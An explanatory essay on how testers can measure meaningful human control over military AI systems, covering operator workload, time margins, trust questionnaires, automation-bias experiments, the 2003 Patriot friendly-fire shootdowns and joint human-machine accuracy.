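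A single score also hides rapid changes in workload during a mission. The European Defence Agency's annex lists lower workload among the benefits of the drone's software and higher workload among its drawbacks. Both are plausible because the software takes over a difficult final approach, but when the link drops, the operator has to find out what the drone is doing and work out how to recover. A rating at the end of the mission would combine half an hour of low workload with 30 seconds of high workload. Testers learn more by asking for ratings right after each kind of event.

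Like any self-report, the index also depends on memory and candour, and some soldiers may not want to admit that they struggled. A low score may come from a well-designed system or from an operator who has stopped checking.

Questionnaires about teams can also be unsuited to the crew being measured. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), a technical report that reviews such measures, notes that the questions in one scale of team cohesion apply only to people who work in the same place. The scale would therefore not suit the many drone crews whose members work in different places.

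### Eyes, heart and brain

Researchers can take physiological measures without interrupting the operator or relying on her opinion. An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate many times a second where she is looking. In the four-aircraft example, it could record when she first looks at a strike proposal and whether she ever looks at the people beside the vehicle. Mental effort tends to widen the pupils and make the intervals between heartbeats more regular, and electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in brain activity.

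These signals are hard to interpret because they have more than one cause. Pupils also respond to screen brightness, and pulse to heat and fear, so testers need a baseline for each person and at least one other measure to compare with the signal. People can also look straight at a warning without taking it in. Eye tracking is therefore more useful for ruling out control than for establishing it. An operator who never looked at the part of the screen showing the civilians almost certainly didn't check for them, but one who did look may still have misunderstood what she saw.

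*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that people's perception of an AI teammate affected how well the team performed, and that their behaviour and physiological responses reflected this. Participants also rated how helpful each teammate had been, but they had only three possible answers, a coarse measure compared with the continuous recordings.

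Its researchers published their anonymised data and code. The data behind *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a study of human-AI teams involving a brain-computer interface, are not public because Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which funded the work, restricts their release. Other researchers can ask for them. Such restrictions matter more here than in most fields because physiological results depend heavily on how analysts clean the signal.

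### Predicting the machine

In a prediction test, testers show an operator the start of a scenario, stop it before the system acts, and ask her what the system will do next and how sure she is. They then let the system run and compare her answer with what it does. They record her confidence because an operator who is sure of a wrong prediction won't check what the system is doing.

If too many scenarios have the same correct answer, operators can pass this test without knowing anything about the software. Under the hypothetical requirements given earlier for the four aircraft, operators must correctly predict, in 9 of 10 scenarios, whether the software will propose a strike. If it proposes one in 90 of 100 scenarios, an operator who always answers yes will meet that threshold. Testers can avoid this by using equal numbers of scenarios with and without a proposal, or by scoring the two groups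 separately.

They should also include the situations in which the software behaves oddly. A good example from the European Defence Agency's annex is when the drone loses sight of its target. It might try to find the same vehicle again, or it might look for another. An operator who doesn't know which it will do can't judge whether it is safe to switch on the autonomous mode, particularly when vehicles are throwing up dust. The annex adds that newer versions of the software may behave differently, so operators will have to revise their expectations through training. A good result from last year may therefore not apply to the current version.

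Prediction tests usually give people time to think. An operator who predicts the software's behavior well in a classroom may do much worse with three other aircraft on her screen, so testers should repeat some of the questions during a busy simulated mission.

### The time margin

An operator can know all this and still act too late. The time margin is the time available minus the time she needs:

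*M* = *T* − (*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* + *s*)

Here *T* is the time between the alert and the moment when stopping the strike becomes impossible. The operator needs *n* seconds to notice the proposal, *u* to understand the situation and the reasons for the proposal, *d* to decide and *a* to work the control. The command then needs *s* seconds to reach the aircraft and take effect. If *M* is negative, the operator had no control over that strike at that moment, regardless of her formal role in the loop.

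Suppose the project adds the alarm described earlier but keeps the 40-second window. Testers run 60 simulated proposals, half of them mistaken, without telling the operators which are which. The operators stop 26 of the 30 mistaken strikes in time, or 87 per cent. Thirty trials are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but the project manager might still present the result as good evidence of human control.

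But a full check typically takes 56 seconds, even with the alarm. The operators can't have been doing one.

| Step, in seconds | Full check | Typical successful stop | Stop with a slow data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Understand | 40 | 17 | 21 |
| Decide | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transmit | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 33 | 41 |
| Margin out of 40 | −16 | +7 | −1 |

The operators saved the time by studying the vehicle more briefly and not checking what the software had relied on. When testers asked them afterwards what was wrong with the proposal, they answered correctly for only 15 of the 26 strikes they had stopped. So they made an informed choice in time in half of the 30 trials.

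The other 30 proposals, which were sound, support the same conclusion, because operators stopped 12 of them too. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, suggest sorting interventions into the four categories of signal detection theory, a standard way to score how well people pick out a signal from noise. Their proposal concerns operators who step in when a robot should have handed over a moral decision but didn't. For the four aircraft, stopping a mistaken strike would be a hit (26), letting one through a miss (4), stopping a sound strike a false alarm (12) and leaving one alone a correct rejection (18). Verhagen and colleagues argue that false alarms are less of a problem for human control than misses are. But false alarms still matter as evidence, because an operator who stops 40 per cent of sound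 strikes will get some of her hits merely because she stops strikes readily.

The four failures have different causes. In three of them, the operator was busy with another aircraft and took at least 24 seconds to notice the alarm, and the weapon was released while she was still studying the vehicle. Nobody knows how much longer she would have needed, so these trials have no total time. Leaving them out of the average margin would make the design look better than it is. Even a complete average would be misleading, because 20 spare seconds in one trial don't make up for too little time in another. The share of trials with a positive margin is more useful.

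In the fourth failure, the operator pressed the stop control after 38 seconds, but a weak connection delayed the command, which arrived a second late. Her console would have recorded a successful stop. Testers therefore have to take the final time from the aircraft.

Engineers could address the operator's late noticing by giving her fewer aircraft, and the slow link by telling operators to act sooner when the signal is poor. She would still need more time, or less to examine, to do the check she skipped.

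### Experiments that measured control directly

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, proposed three measures of human control in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021): whether people feel in control, whether the team's behaviour complies with ethical guidelines, and whether that behaviour matches the person's own moral values. Their experiment tried out the first measure.

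Seven health professionals decided whether simulated patients in a pandemic should go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each participant first worked alone, and then with a software agent under three arrangements. The agent first gave advice and left every decision to the person. It then handled the routine patients and passed the morally difficult ones to the person, who could change the division. Finally, it made every decision using preferences the person had given in a questionnaire, and the person could only watch. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, gave them short questionnaires and interviewed them.

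Participants felt most in control when the agent only advised. They felt less in control when it shared the work, and most found it hard to keep track of all the patients. When it worked alone, they felt no control and were uncomfortable. They rarely read the agent's explanations because they felt too rushed, although they later called the explanations useful. One said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. As in the invented trial, people under time pressure skipped the check that would have shown whether the machine was right.

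The study is also a reason to be careful about asking people whether they feel in control. Under the advice arrangement, many participants took a disagreement with the agent as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the advice represented what doctors generally do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise.

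The autonomous arrangement produced the opposite mismatch. Participants had set rules that could change who got a bed, but none of them experienced this as control. The agent scored each patient's severity from 1 to 3, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each preference the participant had stated, such as for younger patients or parents. The threshold for intensive care was 2.5, so two preferences in a patient's favour could move someone with average symptoms from a ward to intensive care. Commanders who set limits on a weapon in advance may feel equally detached from what it does, which would matter if they then supervised it less carefully.

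This was early, exploratory work. Participants used the arrangements in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the differences, and one person missed the shared arrangement because of a technical fault. The agents followed simple hand-written rules, unlike much of today's software. The paper reports in one place that three participants preferred the advice arrangement and in another that all of them did, while five ranked it first. The study didn't measure how often participants followed wrong advice, so the evidence for undue influence comes only from their own reports.

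TNO later moved closer to the abilities in the NATO definition. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, replaced compliance with guidelines by "moral ability", meaning whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well. In their study, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town, working with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot on a search and rescue mission.

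The soldiers felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Some also said that control should not mean more work, such as having to approve many of the robot's actions. In response, the researchers added requirements for the next design to keep soldiers aware of the robot's location and activities and to limit how much they had to communicate with it. This is a sensible use of a small trial, but the chapter reports only the soldiers' remarks and no scores, so it can't show how much control they had.

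Verhagen and colleagues, who include a TNO researcher, asked a focus group of five experts how to quantify control. They recommended combining ratings by the operator, objective measures of situation awareness and performance during a simulation, and interviews afterwards to find out why things went as they did.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) has since compared ratings with behaviour on a larger scale. Twenty-four people used a driving simulator in Delft. The car controlled its own speed and helped to steer past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated drive, it headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away. In one mode, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel throughout. In the other, the automation stopped steering when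 the driver turned the wheel and resumed afterwards.

Reaction time ran from the start of the car's dangerous manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response. It corresponds roughly to the early steps of the time margin. It doesn't show whether the response was enough, so the researchers also recorded the shortest time to collision. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the car would hit the motorcyclist if both kept the same speed and direction. Drivers who shared the steering throughout reacted sooner, and their shortest time to collision was longer.

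The drivers' ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between the two, and the data supported only one, that drivers felt the car understood them less when the wheel resisted them. The car was following a recorded path and couldn't understand anyone. Contrary to the prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. The researchers think that a late reaction may call for a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. The reversed link may also be a fluke, because they ran 15 tests and roughly one in 20 would look significant by luck alone. Either way, the results give no reason to accept high ratings in place of measured reaction times.

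The drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university community. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated drive. People who have gone months without a failure are probably slower. Testers of military systems face the same difficulty, because they have to plant far more mistakes than operators would normally meet to see enough in an afternoon. They can reduce it by mixing in long uneventful runs and by recruiting crews at the end of a night shift. The annex's drone operator would be a realistic participant, because her next drone is ready to fly as soon as her attack is over.

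### After the system is in service

Several of these instruments can't be used once a system is in service, because nobody can freeze a real mission and an operator under fire won't fill in six scales after each decision. Conroy, a speaker at the session that Helmer and colleagues recorded, said that methods such as eye tracking and self-reports need adapting for systems that require continuous monitoring. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), a NATO research group concluded in a January report that human control needs attention throughout a system's life, and set out 17 approaches, including measures of situation awareness.

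The biggest difference between laboratory and field measurement is that testers in a laboratory know which proposals are mistaken. A unit in the field may learn this weeks later or never, so it can't count in real time how many mistakes operators catch or miss. But software can log, without interrupting anyone, how long operators take to respond, how often they open the evidence behind a proposal, how many alerts arrive at once, how long the crew has been on duty and how long commands take to reach the aircraft.

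Such records show changes clearly but do little to explain them. Suppose the typical response time to a proposal falls from 31 seconds to 12 over three months. The crew may have become more skilled, or it may have stopped checking the proposals. The logs might show that operators now open the evidence half as often, which would be worrying, but experienced people also learn what they can safely skip. To find out which, the unit has to take the same crew back to the simulator, plant some mistaken proposals and repeat the freezes and prediction tests. It can decide in advance how large a change will trigger this retest.

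Operators will also behave differently if they think the records may be used against them. The European Defence Agency's annex recommends a "just culture" after accidents, in which the defence force shares responsibility for what went wrong and supports the operator. The same approach would protect routine monitoring, because if commanders reprimand operators for slow responses, they will respond faster, probably by checking less.

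## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An operator may be right to stop checking a system's proposals if the system is good enough for the job. To find out whether she is right, testers have to separate three things that people often call "trust". Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. Trust is a person's attitude towards relying on the system. Reliance is how the person acts on the system's output, whether by accepting, rejecting or checking it.

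Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same. If the four-aircraft operator hears that the same software caused a mistaken strike elsewhere, she may trust it less, though the software is no worse and she still follows the same procedure with each proposal. If an update makes the software worse at recognising lorries, it becomes less trustworthy, but her trust and reliance will stay the same until she notices. When three alerts arrive together, she may let through proposals that she would have checked on a quiet night, though neither the software nor her opinion of it has changed.

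Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness in each situation, not only on average. If the software performs well in open desert and badly in towns, a well-calibrated operator trusts it more in the desert than in towns.

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong output. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite failure is disuse, in which people reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, citing the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

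### Counting the two errors

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. In a hypothetical test, two operators each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and can only accept or reject each one. Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
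| Right recommendations accepted | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90 + 2 = 92 | 85 + 7 = 92 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 5.6% |

The two operators score the same on correct decisions, but A accepts eight wrong recommendations, while B accepts only three and also rejects five sound ones. Which operator a commander should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If each wrong acceptance does harm *w* and each wrong rejection does harm *r*, A's errors do 8*w* of harm and B's do 3*w* + 5*r*, so B is better whenever *w* is greater than *r*. A wrong acceptance is usually worse in a strike on a vehicle, because the aircraft can often take another look. It may not be worse when the recommendation is a warning that a missile is about to hit a ship.

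The tie also depends on the software being right nine times in ten. Suppose bad weather reduces this to six in ten, and the operators keep accepting the same shares of right and wrong recommendations. A then makes 68 correct decisions and B about 85. The testers could not have predicted this difference from the good-weather totals.

The two rates are more informative than the total, but over-reliance is hard to estimate because testers see so few wrong outputs. With 95 per cent confidence, B's true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent and A's from 44 to 97, so the ranges overlap. Better software makes over-reliance even harder to estimate because it produces fewer errors to count. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review reporting that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore be most likely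 to accept wrong outputs when such outputs are rare.

Testers also need to check whether the operator actually accepted a strike that went ahead. In the invented trial of 60 proposals described earlier, 4 of the 30 mistaken strikes went ahead, but the operators accepted none of them. In each case, they ran out of time or the stop command arrived too late. Counting these four as acceptances would wrongly suggest over-reliance of 13 per cent. When a strike goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, a simple log of vetoes looks the same whether the operator agreed, ran out of time or never saw the alert.

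### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. One of the most common is a set of 12 statements that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. The user rates each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will have a harmful outcome. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable, provides security or is familiar to the user. Testers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

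This average makes sense if trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, as Jian and her colleagues proposed. But later analyses of people's answers found two related factors (groups of statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together), one for trust and one for distrust. The average can be especially misleading for a weapon, because an operator may agree that its actions will have a harmful outcome when harm is its purpose.

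Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of measures for human-robot interaction, found other weaknesses in the scale (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). Its developers tested words, then used statements in the final version without reporting how they derived them. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The reviewers also found no test of validity, which would show whether the scale measures what it is meant to measure. Newer research across several uses of AI supports its validity, but the scale had already been in use for two decades.

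The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is shorter and comes from defence testing. Users rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Four statements cover the user's understanding of what the system should do, what it can do, its limitations and how it carries out tasks. The other five cover performance: whether the system helps the user achieve her goals, performs consistently, performs as it should, gives information she is comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises her. Its developers tested it on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both, the answers formed these two factors, and the factor scores predicted scores on related psychological measures. Testers should report the two scores separately, because a user who rates performance high and her own understanding low is relying on a system she can't explain.

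Porter and Fealing (*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, 2022) justify the test by saying that researchers could previously learn about trust only by observing reliance. This overlooks the Jian scale, but Porter and Fealing are right to want a separate measure, since a busy operator may rely on software she distrusts. Newer questionnaires are being developed. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (*Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, 2025) object that earlier research treated trust as one-way, from a supervisor to a machine, and in a single context.

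A high score on any of these questionnaires is no evidence that a system deserves trust. An operator who rates the statement "The system is reliable" gives her opinion, based on what she has seen. She may sincerely give top marks because she has seen only easy cases, or because she let mistaken strikes through and never learned that they were mistakes. TOAST's statements about understanding have the same weakness, because an operator cannot allow for limitations she doesn't know about. The US Army psychologist John Hawley (2007) makes this point about questionnaires in general in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, warning that operators unfamiliar with a system's new functions often "don't know what they don't know".

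Evidence of trustworthiness has to come from testing the system itself under the stated conditions. Trust scores become useful once testers can compare them with that evidence. For example, testers could have crews work with two versions of the software, one of which engineers have secretly made worse. If the crews give both versions the same trust scores, their trust doesn't reflect the software's trustworthiness.

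### Experiments with advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a national security setting by surveying 9,016 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

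After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to look. Participants answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

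People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, while those who know more learn its limits. People also changed their answers more often when the adviser was said to have been extensively tested, and less often when they themselves had done well during practice.

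This is weaker evidence about automation bias than it seems, because the main measure counts every change of answer. A person who corrects a mistake on good advice counts the same as one who gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice.

An analysis in the appendix, which covers only changes from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, comes closer to measuring calibration. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that corrected an answer rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. But the evidence about real experts is thin, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

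In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They analysed errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18 per cent. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

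Even the higher figures understate over-reliance as defined above, because they leave out participants who had already chosen the wrong answer and kept it when the AI agreed with them.

The cadets did better, but it isn't clear why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this, but it can't adjust for every difference between volunteers at a military academy in 2025 and members of the public in 2022. Neither group faced real consequences for wrong answers.

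The paper's finding on disuse is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice from the AI in 229 of 516 rounds, and conclude that people discount right advice more often than they follow wrong advice. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets would have rejected right advice almost nine times in ten, which is implausible for people who identified most of the practice aircraft correctly. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

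Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the same information made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other. The cadets were responding sensibly to what they had been told about testing, and soldiers in a real unit would probably do the same, even if the tests had covered a different kind of war.

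### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its software was much simpler than today's AI, but its operators also had to decide whether to believe a machine's classification.

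The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a signal to the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have replied automatically with a code. It did not reply, most likely because it had lost power without warning the two men on board. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

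The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

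The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is better supported because the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. The board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

But according to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training did not focus on identifying false alarms. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it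 was tracking, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training. The crew had relied on the system as much as the Army wanted them to. The US investigation concluded that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news report.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put a person back in the loop by keeping Patriot launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were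 in automatic mode, so he didn't foresee that his order would cause the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor, searching for a missile that did not exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a slightly different official finding. US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If so, having people in three places gave no protection, probably because they were all looking at output from similar equipment.

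The crews' trust might have suited a different war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators who trusted the software, was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every real missile but mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. With 500 enemy missiles and only 1,000 friendly sorties, the same software would have been wrong in about one warning in 5,000, and would have deserved the crews' trust.

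In the war, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. To calculate an over-reliance rate, we would also need to know how many other false tracks appeared and how many of them the crews rejected. A trust questionnaire before the war would probably have produced high scores, which a commander could easily have taken as good news.

The Army has since included similar incidents in its training, and operators now learn how to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported that friendly fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a later test of upgraded software. Ten years after that report, Hawley had come to doubt that people can reliably supervise such a system at all, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens.

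### Whether explanations help

Explaining the software's output might not have saved the Tornado, although designers often suggest such explanations so that operators can recognise when its reasons are bad. An accurate explanation would have been that the object was flying like an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the IFF signal, which would probably have made the crew more confident. The crew needed to know that the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft, and that a friendly aircraft with broken equipment wouldn't answer either.

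Civilian experiments point to the same problem. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people use an AI's help to judge whether product reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported a similar effect with language models in 2025. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty helped people judge the answers better.

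Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in 2023 with mazes, when an explanation made checking the AI's route much easier for people than solving the maze themselves. Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

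A message that the vehicle is a 92 per cent match for a rocket launcher gives the four-aircraft operator nothing to check. If the software instead shows the original image beside a copy marking the object on the roof that it classified as a launch tube, she may see at once that the object is a ladder. She still needs time to look. TNO's participants, sorting simulated patients, mostly skipped the explanations because they felt too rushed.

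Another approach is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar ways of making people think, and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. Horowitz and Kahn also had participants answer before they saw any advice. Their experiment, and the one at West Point, may therefore underestimate automation bias among people using software that shows its proposal first.

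A project can test whether its explanations help by giving comparable crews the same cases with and without them, and measuring how often each crew accepts wrong proposals and rejects right ones. Suppose that, without explanations, operators accept 40 per cent of wrong proposals and reject 15 per cent of right ones. With explanations, they accept 55 per cent of wrong proposals and reject 5 per cent of right ones. If 90 in every 100 proposals are right, correct decisions rise from 82.5 to 90 per 100, which makes the explanations look like a success. But operators also accept more of the software's mistakes, because they have become more willing to accept its proposals without getting better at telling which ones are right.

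## Measuring the human and the machine as one system

An algorithm's test score shows how often it is right when it works alone. In service, the result also depends on which outputs the crew accepts or overturns. Helmer and colleagues argued in Seoul that algorithm scores therefore don't predict performance in the field, and that testers should treat the people who affect a system's performance as part of it. They noted that even without AI, operators keep surprising designers by how they use new equipment or by not using it.

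### Joint accuracy

Their comparison of a 95 per cent reliable algorithm with a 90 per cent one is easier to follow with a formula for joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Let *r* be the share of the machine's outputs that are right, *o* the rate at which operators overturn right outputs, and *c* the rate at which they catch wrong ones. Then joint accuracy is

*J* = *r*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *r*)*c*

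Here *o* is the same as under-reliance, and *c* is 100 per cent minus over-reliance. With invented rates for the operators, the two systems compare like this:

| | More accurate algorithm | Less accurate algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine accuracy, *r* | 95% | 90% |
| Right outputs overturned, *o* | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs caught, *c* | 20% | 70% |
| Right outputs accepted, *r*(1 − *o*) | 93.1% of all outputs | 89.1% of all outputs |
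| Wrong outputs caught, (1 − *r*)*c* | 1.0% of all outputs | 7.0% of all outputs |
| Joint accuracy, *J* | 94.1% | 96.1% |

The team with the less accurate algorithm outperforms the other team by two percentage points. The team with the more accurate algorithm does worse than that algorithm would alone, because in 1,000 outputs the operators catch 10 mistakes but overturn 19 right answers.

Operators raise joint accuracy only if (1 − *r*)*c* > *ro*, or equivalently *c*/*o* > *r*/(1 − *r*). With the 90 per cent algorithm, they must be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 for a 95 per cent algorithm and 99 for a 99 per cent algorithm. Very good software therefore leaves operators little room to improve joint accuracy, although they may still prevent some of its worst mistakes.

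The formula assumes that an operator who overturns a wrong output then makes the right decision. That is true when she can only allow or stop a strike on one vehicle. But if the software picks one target out of 20, she may reject a wrong target and then choose another wrong one. If she chooses the right target only half the times she rejects a wrong one, the joint accuracy becomes 93.6 per cent for the more accurate algorithm and 92.6 per cent for the less accurate one, so the ranking reverses.

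The formula also counts a wrong strike and a sound strike that is blocked as equally bad, and it leaves out targets that the software never flags. It ignores time, so a stop command that arrives too late has to count as a miss. It treats *o* and *c* as independent of *r*, which is probably its least realistic assumption.

### How people respond to a better machine

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when they have a better algorithm. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that included a maths test, so he could mark every decision right or wrong. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive recommendations from an algorithm that was right always, about 85 per cent of the time or about 75 per cent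 of the time, or to receive no recommendations. They knew how accurate their algorithm was, and practised before judging the 32 applications that counted.

On average, recruiters with an algorithm did better than those without. But those with the 75 per cent algorithm did better than those with the 85 per cent one. The 75 per cent group also spent longer on each application and followed the recommendations less often. The difference in performance between the two groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On the count of right and wrong decisions, which is what *J* measures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

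Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker algorithm's benefit. When the algorithm was perfect, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they sometimes overruled it. An expert's willingness to disagree can raise both *c* and *o*, and whether it helps depends on how often the machine is wrong.

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* notes that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend simply using worse software. But his findings mean that testers can't assume the rates *o* and *c*, measured with one algorithm, will hold for a better one.

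People may also cope better with a machine whose mistakes they can predict. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) examined cases in which a person either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the problem herself. The researchers trained models to maximize the team's expected performance and found that the most accurate model was not always the best for the team. These results depend on assumptions about the person's skill and how serious mistakes are.

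Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses a close relative of the joint accuracy formula:

expected team error = *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*)

*A* is the AI's accuracy, *R* is the chance that a clinician follows its advice, and *p* is her accuracy when she decides for herself. Unlike *o* and *c*, a single *R* does not capture her ability to tell right advice from wrong. But in Tajima's model *R* rises with *A*, by about 5 percentage points for a novice on a moderately complex task when the AI's accuracy goes from 75 to 95 per cent. That estimate comes from nine data points, all from experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima describes the model's results as illustrative.

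### Why tens of people are not enough

Estimates of *o* and *c* have to come from trials with people. The shortage of operators keeps those trials small, which leaves a wide range of possible values for both. The shortage doesn't affect estimates of *r*, which come from running the software alone.

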